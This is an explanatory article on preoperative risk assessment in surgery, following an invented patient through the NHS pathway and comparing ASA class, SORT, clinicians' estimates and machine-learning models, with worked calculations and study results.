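# AI in preoperative assessment: surgical risk prediction, its safety, and why clinicians decide who is fit for surgery

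## What is decided before an operation, and by whom?

Preoperative assessment is the review of a patient's health before surgery. Clinicians use it to estimate the risk of the operation, lower that risk where they can, and plan the anaesthetic and the care that follows. It can range from one online form for a healthy young man with a damaged knee to several clinics and weeks of treatment for a frail patient with cancer. Software already does some of the arithmetic, and newer systems could do more, including language models (AI systems trained on text, which can read a patient's notes and write an assessment). At the start of 2025, Lamperti, Romero and colleagues judged that AI was still far from established in daily practice (*Preoperative assessment of adults undergoing elective noncardiac surgery*, written for the European Society of Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care).

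The tasks such systems might usefully take over depend on what people do now. England's National Health Service (NHS) has set out the steps in some detail, so this section follows one patient through them.

### From referral to the operating theatre

Mrs Hall, an invented patient, is 78. She has heart failure, meaning her heart pumps too weakly for her body's needs, and one flight of stairs leaves her breathless. Her family doctor finds that she is anaemic and refers her to hospital, where a camera test shows bowel cancer. A surgeon proposes removing the affected part of her bowel, ideally within a month.

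The Centre for Perioperative Care, a UK body that represents several medical colleges and associations, wants patients to fill in a health screening questionnaire as early as possible, for instance at referral or at the first surgical clinic. In its guide to early screening, NHS England (2025) says screening should happen, at the latest, as soon as possible after the patient joins a waiting list. Some hospitals have turned the questionnaire into software that also sorts patients. The London tool in Health Innovation Network's *Evaluation of the Digital Early Screening Tool on the GSTT Perioperative Pathway* (2026) gives each patient a complexity score of low or medium/high, which guides what happens next. Southampton's version rates patients red, amber or green. About a quarter of patients in the Southampton pilot needed help to complete the form, usually a short phone call.

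A coordinator with no clinical training may collect these forms and do a first sort. NHS England requires registered professionals to supervise that work and does not allow non-clinical staff to make clinical decisions alone.

Many patients need little further assessment. Chisnall and Simpson (2025), in *Patient-Centred Preoperative Assessment*, give the example of a 34-year-old man with no other illnesses who needs keyhole knee surgery. The questionnaire gives the hospital all the information it needs, so he gets his instructions by email and makes no separate visit for assessment. If a low-risk patient needs a swab or a basic test, a healthcare assistant can run the appointment. Experienced nurses, working from guidelines, run the screening and the clinics for people at medium and higher risk. This leaves senior clinicians free for cases where they must weigh several competing risks and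 benefits.

Mrs Hall's answers put her on the high-risk route. A preoperative assessment nurse takes a full history, examines her, and arranges blood tests and a tracing of her heart's rhythm. Because of her heart failure, she also has an ultrasound scan of the heart to measure the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves it with each beat. The next step is to measure how much exertion she can manage. The cheapest method is the Duke Activity Status Index, a questionnaire about everyday tasks. A six-minute walk gives more information, and a cardiopulmonary exercise test, which records her breathing and heart while she exercises, gives the most. But the exercise test requires equipment and trained staff, and some of the patients whose results would matter most cannot move well enough to do it.

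The nurse's entries also feed a risk calculator. Chisnall and Simpson report that staff at Colchester Hospital built the formula of one such calculator, the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), into the assessment software. In the year before the change, fewer than half of 109 audited patients had a risk score; in the ten months after, all of them did. Suppose that Mrs Hall's calculator estimates a 6% chance that she will die within 30 days of surgery.

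An anaesthetist, the doctor responsible for anaesthesia, now reviews the results and talks to her. As part of the review, the anaesthetist grades her general health by ASA class, named after the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2014). The society last amended its definitions and examples in 2020.

| ASA class | Definition | Examples in adults |
|---|---|---|
| I | Normal healthy patient | Non-smoker who drinks little or no alcohol |
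| II | Mild systemic disease | Current smoker; well-controlled diabetes or high blood pressure |
| III | Severe systemic disease | Poorly controlled diabetes; moderately reduced ejection fraction; heart attack more than three months ago |
| IV | Severe systemic disease that is a constant threat to life | Severely reduced ejection fraction; heart attack within the past three months; sepsis |
| V | Moribund patient with no expectation of survival without the operation | Ruptured aneurysm; massive trauma |
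| VI | Declared brain-dead patient, undergoing organ removal for donation | |

An added "E" marks an emergency. Mrs Hall's scan shows a moderate reduction, so she is class III; a severe reduction would have put her in class IV. American Society of Anesthesiologists (2026), the latest restatement of the system, notes that patients in class III or above generally need a more extensive evaluation before the anaesthetic. The class describes her illnesses but not the operation, so it cannot predict her risk by itself. Assigning a class also takes judgement, and anaesthetists often disagree about which class a patient belongs in.

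She then discusses all this with her surgeon and, if her risk is high, with an anaesthetist or a physician who specialises in surgical patients. The Centre for Perioperative Care suggests using the acronym BRAN to guide the conversation: benefits, risks, alternatives, and doing nothing. She usually gives formal consent separately, in the surgical clinic. Under NHS England's rules, the hospital should offer a date for inpatient surgery only after staff have confirmed that the patient is fit or ready for it.

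The decision can still change on the morning of surgery, when the anaesthetist sees Mrs Hall again, assigns the final ASA class, and looks for anything new, such as a chest infection or swollen legs. The theatre team works through the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, which has 19 items in three parts, completed before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The checklist guards against surgical errors, and by the time the team uses it, they should already have decided whether the operation is wise.

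### An estimate, a plan and a decision

Mrs Hall's assessment has produced three separate things. The first is a risk estimate, which gives a probability, or sometimes a risk group, for a stated outcome. Hers is 6%. The second is a plan to reduce the risk, which might include treating her anaemia, adjusting her heart medicines and booking a critical care bed. The third is a fitness decision about whether she should have this operation and anaesthetic now, later after treatment, in a different form, or not at all.

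The risk estimate, the care plan and the decision to operate are easy to confuse because the estimate informs the other two. NICE's *Perioperative care in adults* (2026), a quality standard from the body that issues clinical guidance for England and Wales, has separate statements for risk assessment with a validated tool, clinical assessment, discussion with the patient, and help with risk factors that the patient can change. The plan can follow almost automatically from the estimate. Chisnall and Simpson cite guidance that doctors should consider enhanced care after the operation when predicted 30-day mortality is above 1%, and critical care when it is above 5%. Mrs Hall's predicted mortality is 6%, so her doctors should consider critical care if she has the operation, but neither threshold determines whether she should have it.

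A patient's fitness for surgery depends on the operation and where it is done. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, contrasts cataract surgery under anaesthetic drops with removal of the oesophagus in the same ASA class IV patient. The second operation is clearly more dangerous, although the patient's ASA class is the same. A patient may also be fit for a procedure at a large hospital but unfit for it at a stand-alone surgical centre.

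Urgency also changes the answer. If Mrs Hall were waiting for a new hip, her doctors could spend months on her heart. With a cancer, Chisnall and Simpson warn that delay can be riskier than operating on a patient who is less than ideally prepared. The answer also depends on the alternatives. An aneurysm of the abdominal aorta (a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery) may be repaired through open surgery, repaired from inside the vessel, or left alone. A patient can be fit for one repair and unfit for the other. Open repair is hard on the body but needs little monitoring once it has succeeded, while repair from inside the vessel is easier to survive but commits the patient to surveillance and perhaps to further procedures.

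So NICE allows for delaying surgery, modifying it or not operating. Mrs Hall could have the full operation this month, or wait a few weeks while iron and new medicines take effect. If the tumour threatened to block her bowel, she might have a smaller operation that bypasses the blockage and leaves the cancer in place. Or she could decline surgery and have treatment for her symptoms. Her own view of a 6% risk matters a good deal, and NICE reminds professionals that patients may weigh the benefits and risks differently from them.

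Law and professional rules set limits on who decides whether an operation goes ahead, but in practice it is not always a doctor. The best evidence comes from *The Postponement and Cancellations in Elective Care study* (Bedford, McCone and colleagues, 2026), which used a week's records from November 2024 from English NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Of 2,190 postponements at the assessment stage, anaesthetic staff made the decision in 47.5%, non-medical staff such as assessment nurses in 40.6%, surgical teams in 6.7% and multidisciplinary meetings in 5.1%.

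Some of the nurses' decisions probably involve little discretion. For example, uncontrolled diabetes, the third most common reason for postponement, has a blood-test cut-off. But non-medical staff also made 167 of the 480 decisions to postpone patients who, like Mrs Hall, were due an operation within a month. Bedford and colleagues had expected doctors to make more of these decisions. They recommend involving senior clinicians, such as a consultant anaesthetist and a consultant surgeon together, in any decision to postpone such a patient. NHS England similarly wants a senior decision maker to decide whether a patient who is not yet fit stays on the waiting list during treatment.

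Most of these decisions postponed the operation. Staff removed only 42 patients from the list because the risk was too high, and another 94 no longer needed the operation or chose not to have it. Surgeons will have turned away other patients before they reached a waiting list, and the study could not include them.

### How often operations fall through

Bedford and colleagues also report how often planned operations are cancelled or postponed, a problem that better assessment might reduce. At the 78 trusts with complete data, 1,974 of 19,905 planned procedures (9.9%) were cancelled within 24 hours of the planned time. Assessment clinics had postponed other procedures earlier, at 8.7% of 22,573 appointments. Almost half of the reported postponements happened because the patient still needed a test or a specialist's opinion.

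The wider group of 91 trusts reported 2,165 late cancellations, and the study classed 808 of them (37.3%) as potentially avoidable. A cancellation counted as potentially avoidable if staff could have prevented it, or given the slot to someone else, had they known of the problem three to five days earlier. The breakdown of these cancellations does not support reading the 37.3% as the share that a better risk model could avoid.

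| Reason classed as potentially avoidable | Times given |
|---|---|
| Patient did not attend | 243 |
| Procedure no longer necessary | 128 |
| Procedure not wanted | 122 |
| Pre-existing medical condition | 101 |
| Treatment or surgery deferred | 93 |
| Preoperative instructions not followed | 72 |
| Appointment inconvenient | 49 |

Only the 101 cases of a pre-existing condition clearly concern fitness. For most of the others, a reminder or a phone call would help more than an estimate of mortality. The seven rows add up to 808, but staff could give more than one reason, so the total may count some cancellations twice. A further 127 cancellations, which the authors did not class as potentially avoidable, involved failures in the assessment itself, such as a health problem that nobody had fully investigated. Acute illness was the largest single cause, at 515, and much of it could not have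 been foreseen weeks ahead.

The authors argue for earlier screening, partly so that hospitals can keep a pool of low-risk patients ready to fill gaps. Only 15.7% of the postponed patients had a record of early screening. However, they did not collect this information for patients whose operations went ahead, so the figure cannot show whether screening prevents postponement.

### The tools, and two ways of being accurate

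Four kinds of tool now assist with this work. The oldest is the points score, which anyone can work out on paper. The Revised Cardiac Risk Index, for example, gives a point for each of a handful of risk factors, such as a history of heart failure, and a higher total means a higher risk of heart complications.

A regression calculator such as SORT replaces the points with weights that statisticians have fitted to the records of past patients. It multiplies each fact about the patient (*x*) by its weight (*b*) and adds up the results:

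*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

It then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

SORT's inputs include age, the urgency of the operation and the ASA class, so a clinician's judgement is already inside the number.

Machine-learning models also learn from past records, but they can use far more variables and account for how the effect of one depends on the others. For example, a low blood count might add little to a healthy patient's risk but a lot to Mrs Hall's. This complexity means a clinician can rarely check the calculation by hand.

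Language models differ from these older tools because they work with text. Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity on assigning the ASA class to written cases. A points score or a calculator only gives an estimate, but a language model can as readily draft the plan or write that the patient is fit to proceed. The distinction between these three outputs therefore matters more for language models than for the older tools.

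The accuracy of a tool that predicts probabilities has two parts, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the tool ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a patient who has the outcome was scored higher than one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome.

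A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a tool might double every risk estimate for 1,000 patients in three groups.

| Patients | Deaths within 30 days | Actual rate | Tool's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 300 | 9 | 3% | 6% |
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 30% |

The tool ranks patients well, but it predicts 54 deaths where there were 27. It gives the highest risk estimates to the group with the most deaths and the lowest to the group with the fewest, and its AUROC (counting ties as half) is 0.82. Halving every estimate would bring the predicted total down to 27 but would not change the AUROC, because the order of the patients would stay the same.

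Mrs Hall's predicted risk of 6% puts her in the middle row. Patients like her die at a rate of 3%, which is below the threshold for critical care. She may take up a scarce bed she does not need, or turn down an operation she would have accepted at the true figure. NICE warns that overestimates can lead to needless vigilance and a reluctance to operate. Underestimates can lead staff to overlook preventable risks, or to operate when a non-surgical option would have been better.

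Such errors can arise when developers build a tool on patients from a hospital with a higher death rate, or from years before care improved. External validation checks for them by testing the tool on patients from hospitals or periods outside its training data. If every estimate is double the true risk, a hospital can often correct the estimates by comparing them with its own death rate and rescaling. Poor discrimination is harder to fix because rescaling does not change how the tool ranks patients by risk.

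## How reliable are the risk scores clinicians already use?

Researchers have tested the established surgical risk scores on many groups of patients whose data were not used to build them. The scores rank patients fairly well by their risk of death, but less well by their risk of complications. The percentages they give often need correcting, usually downwards. Most clinicians rely on their own judgement instead, and in a large 2017 comparison that judgement ranked patients about as well as the best score.

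### Four scores in common use

| Score | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Cardiac Risk Index (RCRI) | Six yes-or-no items: high-risk surgery, coronary heart disease, heart failure, stroke or related disease, insulin treatment, poor kidney function on a blood test | 0 to 6 points for the risk of heart complications |
| P-POSSUM | Age, heart and lung function, level of consciousness, blood tests, heart tracing, severity of the operation | One percentage for death and one for complications |
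| ACS NSQIP calculator | 21 items about the patient and the procedure | Risks of up to 19 outcomes within 30 days, including a predicted length of stay |
| SORT | Age, ASA class, urgency, surgical specialty, severity of the operation, cancer | Percentage risk of death within 30 days |

The Revised Cardiac Risk Index (RCRI) can be worked out by hand in about a minute. Mrs Hall, the 78-year-old with heart failure and bowel cancer, scores one point for heart failure and one for a major abdominal operation. Her total of two puts her at intermediate risk. A 50-year-old with the same history would score the same, because the index doesn't include age. Doctors mostly use it to choose who needs further heart tests. Lamperti and colleagues call it the most objective tool available for this purpose, but they also cite a study of 572 patients in which its AUROC for heart attack was only 0.590. Adding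 two blood markers of heart damage and strain raised the AUROC to 0.716.

P-POSSUM is the Portsmouth version of an older score for planned or emergency general surgery. It requires blood results, which fit patients may not have. The ACS NSQIP calculator comes from the American College of Surgeons' quality improvement programme and covers most operations. A surgeon who thinks the calculated risk is too low can raise it on a three-point scale (normal, high or very high risk). The calculator is proprietary, and by 2020 few researchers had evaluated it outside the United States.

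*Preoperative risk prediction tools that predict morbidity risk in adults undergoing surgery* (Wale, Ayres and colleagues, 2025) collected 118 external validation studies of 12 tools in use in Wales and found that no tool predicted complications adequately in every type of surgery. Across studies, it rates the RCRI as fair (an AUROC of at least 0.7 on the review's scale) and P-POSSUM, the ACS NSQIP calculator and the ASA class as poor (at least 0.6). I would not read much into this order, because the reviewers did not appraise the quality of the studies, and the studies used different definitions of complications, which are harder to define and count than deaths.

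### SORT, worked through for one patient

The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) predicts only death. Protopapa, Simpson and colleagues built it from a UK-wide study by the National Confidential Enquiry into Patient Outcome and Death (NCEPOD), as described in *Development and validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)* (2014). According to NCEPOD's *The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)*, a 2015 survey of more than 500 people found that staff were starting to use it mainly in assessment clinics, high-risk clinics, and emergency and surgery departments.

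The formula is short enough to do by hand. Medical Algorithms' *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) of Protopapa et al* lists the weights.

| Item | Weights | Mrs Hall |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 65: 0; 65 to 79: 0.777; 80 or over: 1.591 | 0.777 |
| ASA class | I or II: 0; III: 1.411; IV: 2.388; V: 4.081 | 1.411 |
| Urgency | Elective: 0; expedited: 1.236; urgent: 1.657; immediate: 2.452 | 0 |
| Specialty | Chest, blood vessel or digestive surgery: 0.712; other: 0 | 0.712 |
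| Severity | Major or complex: 0.381; lesser: 0 | 0.381 |
| Cancer | Present: 0.667; absent: 0 | 0.667 |

Her weights add up to 3.948. The formula subtracts a constant and converts the result to a probability:

*z* = 3.948 − 7.366 = −3.418

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^3.418) = 0.032, or 3.2%

Two of her entries are open to argument. Another anaesthetist might think her heart failure severe enough for class IV. Her operation has a date on a waiting list, so "elective" seems right, but a surgeon who worries about the tumour might enter "expedited". The same formula gives these results for the same woman:

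| ASA class | Elective | Expedited |
|---|---|---|
| II | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| III | 3.2% | 10.1% |
| IV | 8.0% | 23.1% |

Her illustrative 6% lies between the two figures for class III. In the elective column, a change of one class also changes the care she might get, even though her heart is the same in all three rows. At 0.8% she is below the 1% threshold for considering enhanced care after surgery, at 3.2% she is above it, and at 8.0% she is also above the 5% threshold for critical care.

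### How much rests on the ASA class

Some of the disagreement between anaesthetists over ASA class comes from the official examples. Well-controlled diabetes is class II and poorly controlled diabetes is class III, but the anaesthetist has to judge where control ends. In SORT, the odds of death rise about fourfold from class II to class III and about 2.7-fold from III to IV.

The class is worth keeping despite this, because it is very informative. Wong, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, recorded the class for 22,631 patients and whether they died in hospital within 30 days of surgery.

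| ASA class | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4,462 | 4 | 0.1% |
| II | 10,192 | 24 | 0.2% |
| III | 6,574 | 120 | 1.8% |
| IV | 1,337 | 131 | 9.8% |
| V | 66 | 38 | 57.6% |

Although anaesthetists' grades are inconsistent, they sort patients into groups with very different death rates. Errors in individual grades partly cancel out across thousands of patients, which improves the score's results in a validation study but doesn't help a patient who was given the wrong grade.

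SORT's dependence on the class also means that a hospital can use it only after somebody has assessed the patient. Kotzé, Lawton and colleagues (2025), in *Development, external validation and integration into clinical workflow of machine learning models*, point out that a hospital therefore cannot use such a score to guide the assessment itself, for instance to pick out patients who need only a phone call.

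### Doctors' guesses about exercise capacity

In almost every assessment, anaesthetists also judge how much exertion the patient can manage. The usual unit is the metabolic equivalent (MET), which is the oxygen a person uses at rest, 3.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. Four METs is the conventional minimum for moderate capacity. In routine practice, a doctor asks a few questions and forms an impression of the patient's capacity.

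*Assessment of functional capacity before major non-cardiac surgery* (Wijeysundera, Pearse and colleagues, 2018) reports the METS study (Measurement of Exercise Tolerance before Surgery), which tested that impression. The study enrolled 1,401 patients due for major planned surgery in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to the protocol, *Measurement of Exercise Tolerance before Surgery (METS) study*, each patient's doctors estimated the patient's capacity. Patients also pedalled an exercise bicycle until symptoms made them stop, filled in the Duke Activity Status Index (DASI), and had a blood test for NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart. The main outcome was death or a non-fatal heart attack.

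*Anesthesia-related unexpected cardiac arrest*, which discusses a case where the preoperative evaluation was misleading, summarises the results. Doctors' estimates had low sensitivity for a peak oxygen use below 14 millilitres per kilogram per minute (four METs), so they missed many patients with poor capacity. The estimates also had no association with outcomes after surgery. The DASI was the only measure that helped to predict death or heart attack.

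The expensive exercise test did not predict that outcome much better. *Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing in Preoperative Assessment* argues against abandoning the test, as some readers proposed, because it shows why a patient's capacity is low, which the questionnaire cannot do. Patients with lower peak oxygen use in METS also had more complications of other kinds. On this view, a clinic should use questionnaires and blood markers to estimate risk, and the exercise test to understand its physical causes. That seems a fair reading, though one weakness affects all of the METS results. Only 27% of the patients screened took part, and people who volunteer to cycle to exhaustion before an operation may be fitter than those who refuse.

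The DASI has its own trap. It asks 12 questions and gives points for each activity, up to 58.2. Suppose Mrs Hall can look after herself (2.75 points), walk indoors (1.75), walk a block or two (2.75), dust (2.7) and vacuum (3.5), but answers no to stairs and everything harder. She scores 13.45. Lamperti and colleagues give the usual conversion to METs:

METs = (0.43 × DASI + 9.6) / 3.5

For Mrs Hall that comes to 4.4 METs, which looks acceptable. But patients with a DASI score of 34 or less have a higher risk of heart injury, complications and new disability, and her score is only 13.45. By this formula, the 34-point cut-off equals 6.9 METs, well above the four-MET cut-off, which equals about 10 points. Beacon Preassessment's *Post-operative Mortality Risk*, a clinic guide, tells staff to run SORT on patients who face major or complex surgery and manage fewer than four METs on the DASI. If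 staff used this conversion, Mrs Hall would be above that threshold and they would not calculate her risk of death.

### Clinicians against SORT, and the two combined

Doctors' estimates did much better in a study by Wong and colleagues than in METS, though they were estimating something different. The study used data from the Second Sprint National Anaesthesia Project (SNAP-2), which covered 274 hospitals, 245 of them in the UK and the rest in Australia and New Zealand. For one week in 2017, staff recorded every adult who had an operation and was due to stay at least one night. An ethical waiver meant they did not need each patient's consent, so the study was not limited to patients who volunteered.

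Before each operation, the team chose one of six ranges for the patient's risk of death within 30 days, from under 1% to over 50%, and recorded how they had reached the estimate. For 78.9% of patients, they used only clinical judgement, the ASA class or both. The 88.7% given in the study's abstract is the share of patients for whom teams used clinical judgement, with or without a score. Teams used P-POSSUM for 6.2% of patients and SORT for 3.3%.

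There were 317 deaths (1.4%). Across the whole group, the AUROC was 0.90 for SORT, 0.89 for P-POSSUM and 0.85 for the Surgical Risk Scale, a simpler score. All three overestimated risk, but SORT did so the least. For the 17,845 patients whose teams had used judgement or the ASA class alone, the researchers then compared the teams' estimates with those from SORT and from a model that combined the teams' estimates with SORT.

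| Method | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' estimates | 0.886 | 0.858–0.914 |
| SORT | 0.900 | 0.877–0.923 |
| Both combined | 0.920 | 0.899–0.940 |

The gap between clinicians and SORT could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.309). The two combined predicted deaths better than either alone. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the combination would assign the higher risk to the one who died about 92 times in 100, against 89 for clinicians alone.

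Doctors did much better in SNAP-2 than in METS, partly because they were answering a different question. A doctor who misjudges how far a patient can walk may still see that the patient is very ill and the operation dangerous. The mix of patients also helped. In SNAP-2, 87 of the 642 patients who needed immediate surgery died (13.6%), against 32 of the 12,061 who had elective surgery (0.3%), and patients whose risks differ this much are easy to rank. An assessment clinic mostly sees planned patients, who are harder to tell apart, so clinicians there should not expect an AUROC of 0.90. Among SNAP-2 patients who met an earlier definition of high risk, the AUROC fell to 0.88 for SORT and 0.85 for clinicians.

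The published coefficients show how the combined model weighs its two ingredients. In the formula below, *S* is SORT's percentage and *c* depends on the clinician's range:

*z* = −6.403 + 0.04028*S* + *c*

The value of *c* is 0 for an estimate under 1%, 1.487 for 1–2.5%, 2.365 for 2.6–5%, 3.074 for 5.1–10%, 4.156 for 10.1–50% and 5.028 above that. With Mrs Hall's SORT result of 3.2%, the model gives:

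| Clinician's estimate | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| 1–2.5% | 0.8% |
| 2.6–5% | 2.0% |
| 5.1–10% | 3.9% |
| 10.1–50% | 10.7% |

In the first three rows, the combined figure is below the range the clinician chose because the model adjusts for clinicians' tendency to overestimate risk. This fits the study's finding that most of the improvement over clinicians' estimates came from moving patients to a lower, more accurate risk. The combined figure still depends heavily on the clinician's estimate. Moving Mrs Hall from the 2.6–5% range to the 5.1–10% range doubles her predicted odds of death, and SORT's own figure would have to rise by about 18 percentage points to have the same effect.

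I think the best explanation is that clinicians notice things SORT does not measure. Wong and colleagues suggest these include the severity of other illnesses, frailty, social circumstances, the patient's motivation and the technical difficulty of the operation. The fixed formula, in turn, always gives the same result for the same inputs, regardless of how the anaesthetist is feeling.

The researchers also checked whether the better ranking would matter in use. They calculated net benefit, which credits a tool for each patient it correctly labels high-risk and deducts for each false alarm:

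net benefit = (true positives / all patients) − (false positives / all patients) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The threshold *t* is the risk at which a clinician would call a patient high-risk. At a threshold of 5%, net benefit counts the harm of a false alarm as one nineteenth of the benefit of a correct warning. The combined model had a higher net benefit than SORT across almost the whole range of thresholds. Above about 10%, P-POSSUM and the Surgical Risk Scale had negative net benefit, so a hospital would have done better to label nobody high-risk than to follow them.

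Caution is warranted partly because the researchers built and tested the combined model on the same patients, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. They used a standard resampling method to correct for this, but that can't replace testing the model at new hospitals. The teams were also not blind to other information about risk. And a team that thinks a patient is likely to die will usually act, for example by booking a critical care bed. If the patient then survives, the estimate looks too high even if it was right when the team made it.

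SORT's website now offers the clinician's estimate as an extra input. NCEPOD recommends that it come from senior decision-makers.

### The same score in other hospitals

In 2019, researchers in New Zealand tested the original SORT on 360,140 patients. SORT's AUROC was 0.906, almost exactly the same as in Britain, but it was poorly calibrated. In the SNAP-2 data, SORT was also less well calibrated in Australia and New Zealand than in the UK.

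Other tests have had different results. *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality* reports an AUROC of 0.91 and good calibration in 17,965 patients who had surgery at four Swedish teaching hospitals in the winter of 2015–16. *Validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) and SORT v2* followed 212 pancreatic cancer patients operated on by the same surgical team. Both versions of SORT had an AUROC of 0.98 but predicted too few deaths. Only seven patients died, so two or three fewer deaths could have reversed the calibration result.

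Across these studies, SORT ranks patients by risk consistently well in different countries, but the percentages it predicts are less reliable. One cause is the age of its data. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review, reports that SORT has come to overpredict risk over the years, and Wong and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of all three scores in 2017 to the same process. SORT's weights come from patients who had surgery around 2010. If care has improved since then, a patient with the same six answers now has a lower risk than the formula predicts. Machine-learning models can also rank patients well but predict the wrong percentages. The mortality model that Kotzé and colleagues built in Leeds still ranked patients well in Bradford but predicted too many deaths.

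A hospital should check a risk score on its own patients before using it, as Torlot, Yew and colleagues argue. They tested SORT and a related New Zealand model at Royal Perth Hospital.

### Frailty, and what the guidelines recommend

None of SORT's six items measures frailty, the loss of physical reserve that makes a minor illness or a short hospital stay dangerous for some older people. A frail 78-year-old and one who swims every morning can therefore get the same predicted risk. Clinicians commonly assess frailty at the bedside with the Clinical Frailty Scale, which grades patients from one to nine. Like the ASA class, it depends on the clinician's judgement, and it was not designed for surgery.

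Lamperti and colleagues nevertheless recommend it in the European guideline because it is easy to use and predicts outcomes. They consider frailty testing especially useful for predicting delirium, a sudden state of confusion. If a patient seems frail, they advise having a geriatrician assess memory, nutrition and other illnesses, and delaying the operation for this where possible. But in 2017, SNAP-2 teams used a formal frailty assessment to estimate risk in only 48 of 22,631 patients.

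To assess the heart, the same guideline suggests the RCRI, with a blood test for natriuretic peptides (the family that includes NT-proBNP) for patients who score above two and face high-risk surgery. Mrs Hall scores two, just below that cut-off. For high-risk patients, the guideline also recommends combining the blood test with the DASI. It grades each recommendation by its strength and by the quality of the evidence, and most of this advice on the heart rests on low-quality evidence. Only one of its five recommendations on heart assessment has the top grade, and it advises doctors against relying on a subjective estimate of METs.

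American advice has moved in the same direction. The 2024 guideline from the American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association uses a DASI score of 34 or below as its threshold, according to *Prognostic value of the Duke Activity Status Index for preoperative cardiac risk*. But it is unclear how much any questionnaire adds. Lamperti and colleagues also discuss MET-REPAIR, a later international study in which patients' reports of their own capacity were associated with heart complications but did not improve predictions based on ordinary clinical risk factors.

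### What a percentage cannot say about one patient

If SORT's percentages were perfectly calibrated, Mrs Hall's 3.2% would mean that about 32 of every 1,000 patients with her answers would die within 30 days. It would not show whether she was more like the patients who died or those who survived.

Her answers to SORT's questions are also very coarse. SORT has three age bands, four groups of ASA class, four levels of urgency and three yes-or-no items, so all adults having non-cardiac surgery are sorted into just 384 possible combinations. Mrs Hall has the same combination as some patients aged 65, and as some whose class III illness is in the lungs or kidneys. On her 80th birthday, her predicted risk would jump from 3.2% to 6.9%.

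There is no single correct group to compare her with. If an anaesthetist put her risk at 2.6–5%, the combined model would give 2.0%, and SORT alone would still give 3.2%. Both could be well calibrated, because each figure applies to a different group she belongs to. The SORT figure is for patients with the same six answers, and the combined figure is for patients with the same SORT result whose doctors are equally worried about them. A model that used her frailty score and blood results would place her in a third group and probably give another number. More detail helps, but each added detail leaves fewer similar past patients to learn from.

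Lamperti and colleagues similarly warn that their own guideline gives advice for populations and may not suit a particular patient. They also recommend that high-risk patients complete a World Health Organization disability questionnaire before surgery, which can help inform them about the risk of disability afterwards. Mrs Hall may care more about whether she can live in her own home, which SORT does not predict, than about her 30-day risk of death.

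The data also include only patients who had the operation. Surgeons had already turned others away, perhaps because they looked too frail, so the scores are least dependable for the kind of patient surgeons usually refuse. None of the four scores estimates how long Mrs Hall might live without the operation, which she would need to know to choose between surgery and treatment for her symptoms.

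## Does machine learning predict surgical risk better than those scores?

Machine-learning models rank patients by risk much better than the Revised Cardiac Risk Index (RCRI), somewhat better than the ASA class, and barely better than ordinary regression on the same data. Like SORT's, their predicted risk percentages are often inaccurate when used at a new hospital. Their main advantage over SORT is that software can run some of them on existing records before anyone has examined the patient.

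In 2019, Bihorac and colleagues published MySurgeryRisk, a machine-learning algorithm for predicting major complications and death after surgery. It needed laboratory results, which a hospital may not have when a referral arrives. Researchers have since tried to build models that need less data or use data that the older scores ignore.

### From hospital records to a risk estimate

Developers must first choose an outcome to predict. Death within 30 days is easy to define but rare, so even a large hospital supplies few examples. In *Prediction Model for 30-Day Mortality after Non-Cardiac Surgery Using Machine-Learning Techniques* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2022), the death rate was 0.16%. The model had an AUROC of 0.932 on outside data, but most of the patients it flagged would have survived.

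Combining several outcomes gives a model more events to learn from but makes its predictions harder to interpret. Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) studied 35,702 stays at three Japanese hospitals, excluding emergencies and heart surgery, in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*. Their outcome combined death in hospital, unplanned reoperation, prolonged ventilation, new dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and infection. At least one of these occurred in 3,884 stays (10.9%), and 3,473 of those involved an infection, which the researchers defined as at least 72 hours of antibiotics given for treatment. The models therefore learned mostly to predict long courses of antibiotics. A 20% risk from one of them would not mean that Mrs Hall had a one-in-five chance of dying.

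The next step is to choose when the prediction is made and exclude anything the hospital learns later. Kotzé and colleagues wanted a model that could run as soon as a referral arrived. At the time, the NHS link to family doctors' records could supply only medicines and allergies in a form that software could read, so they limited the model to the medicines list, age, sex, a measure of local deprivation, the proposed operation and the type of admission.

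Leeds and Bradford recorded medicine names differently, and ordinary text matching paired only one of the roughly 9,000 medicines across the two cities. The team therefore used a language model trained on biomedical text to turn each name into a list of numbers, so that similar medicines had similar numbers.

Nishino and colleagues filled in missing blood results by predicting them from the patient's other data. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was missing most often, in 10.4% of stays. They repeated the analysis with ten different sets of filled-in values and got almost the same accuracy. The missing data in Leeds were harder to fill in. More than half of the patients there had no medicines on record. Some took none, while others may have taken medicines that nobody recorded, and the data did not show who belonged to which group.

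The developers then fit the model, often with gradient-boosted trees. Both teams used a version called XGBoost. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that sorts patients into groups. The software builds hundreds of small trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it.

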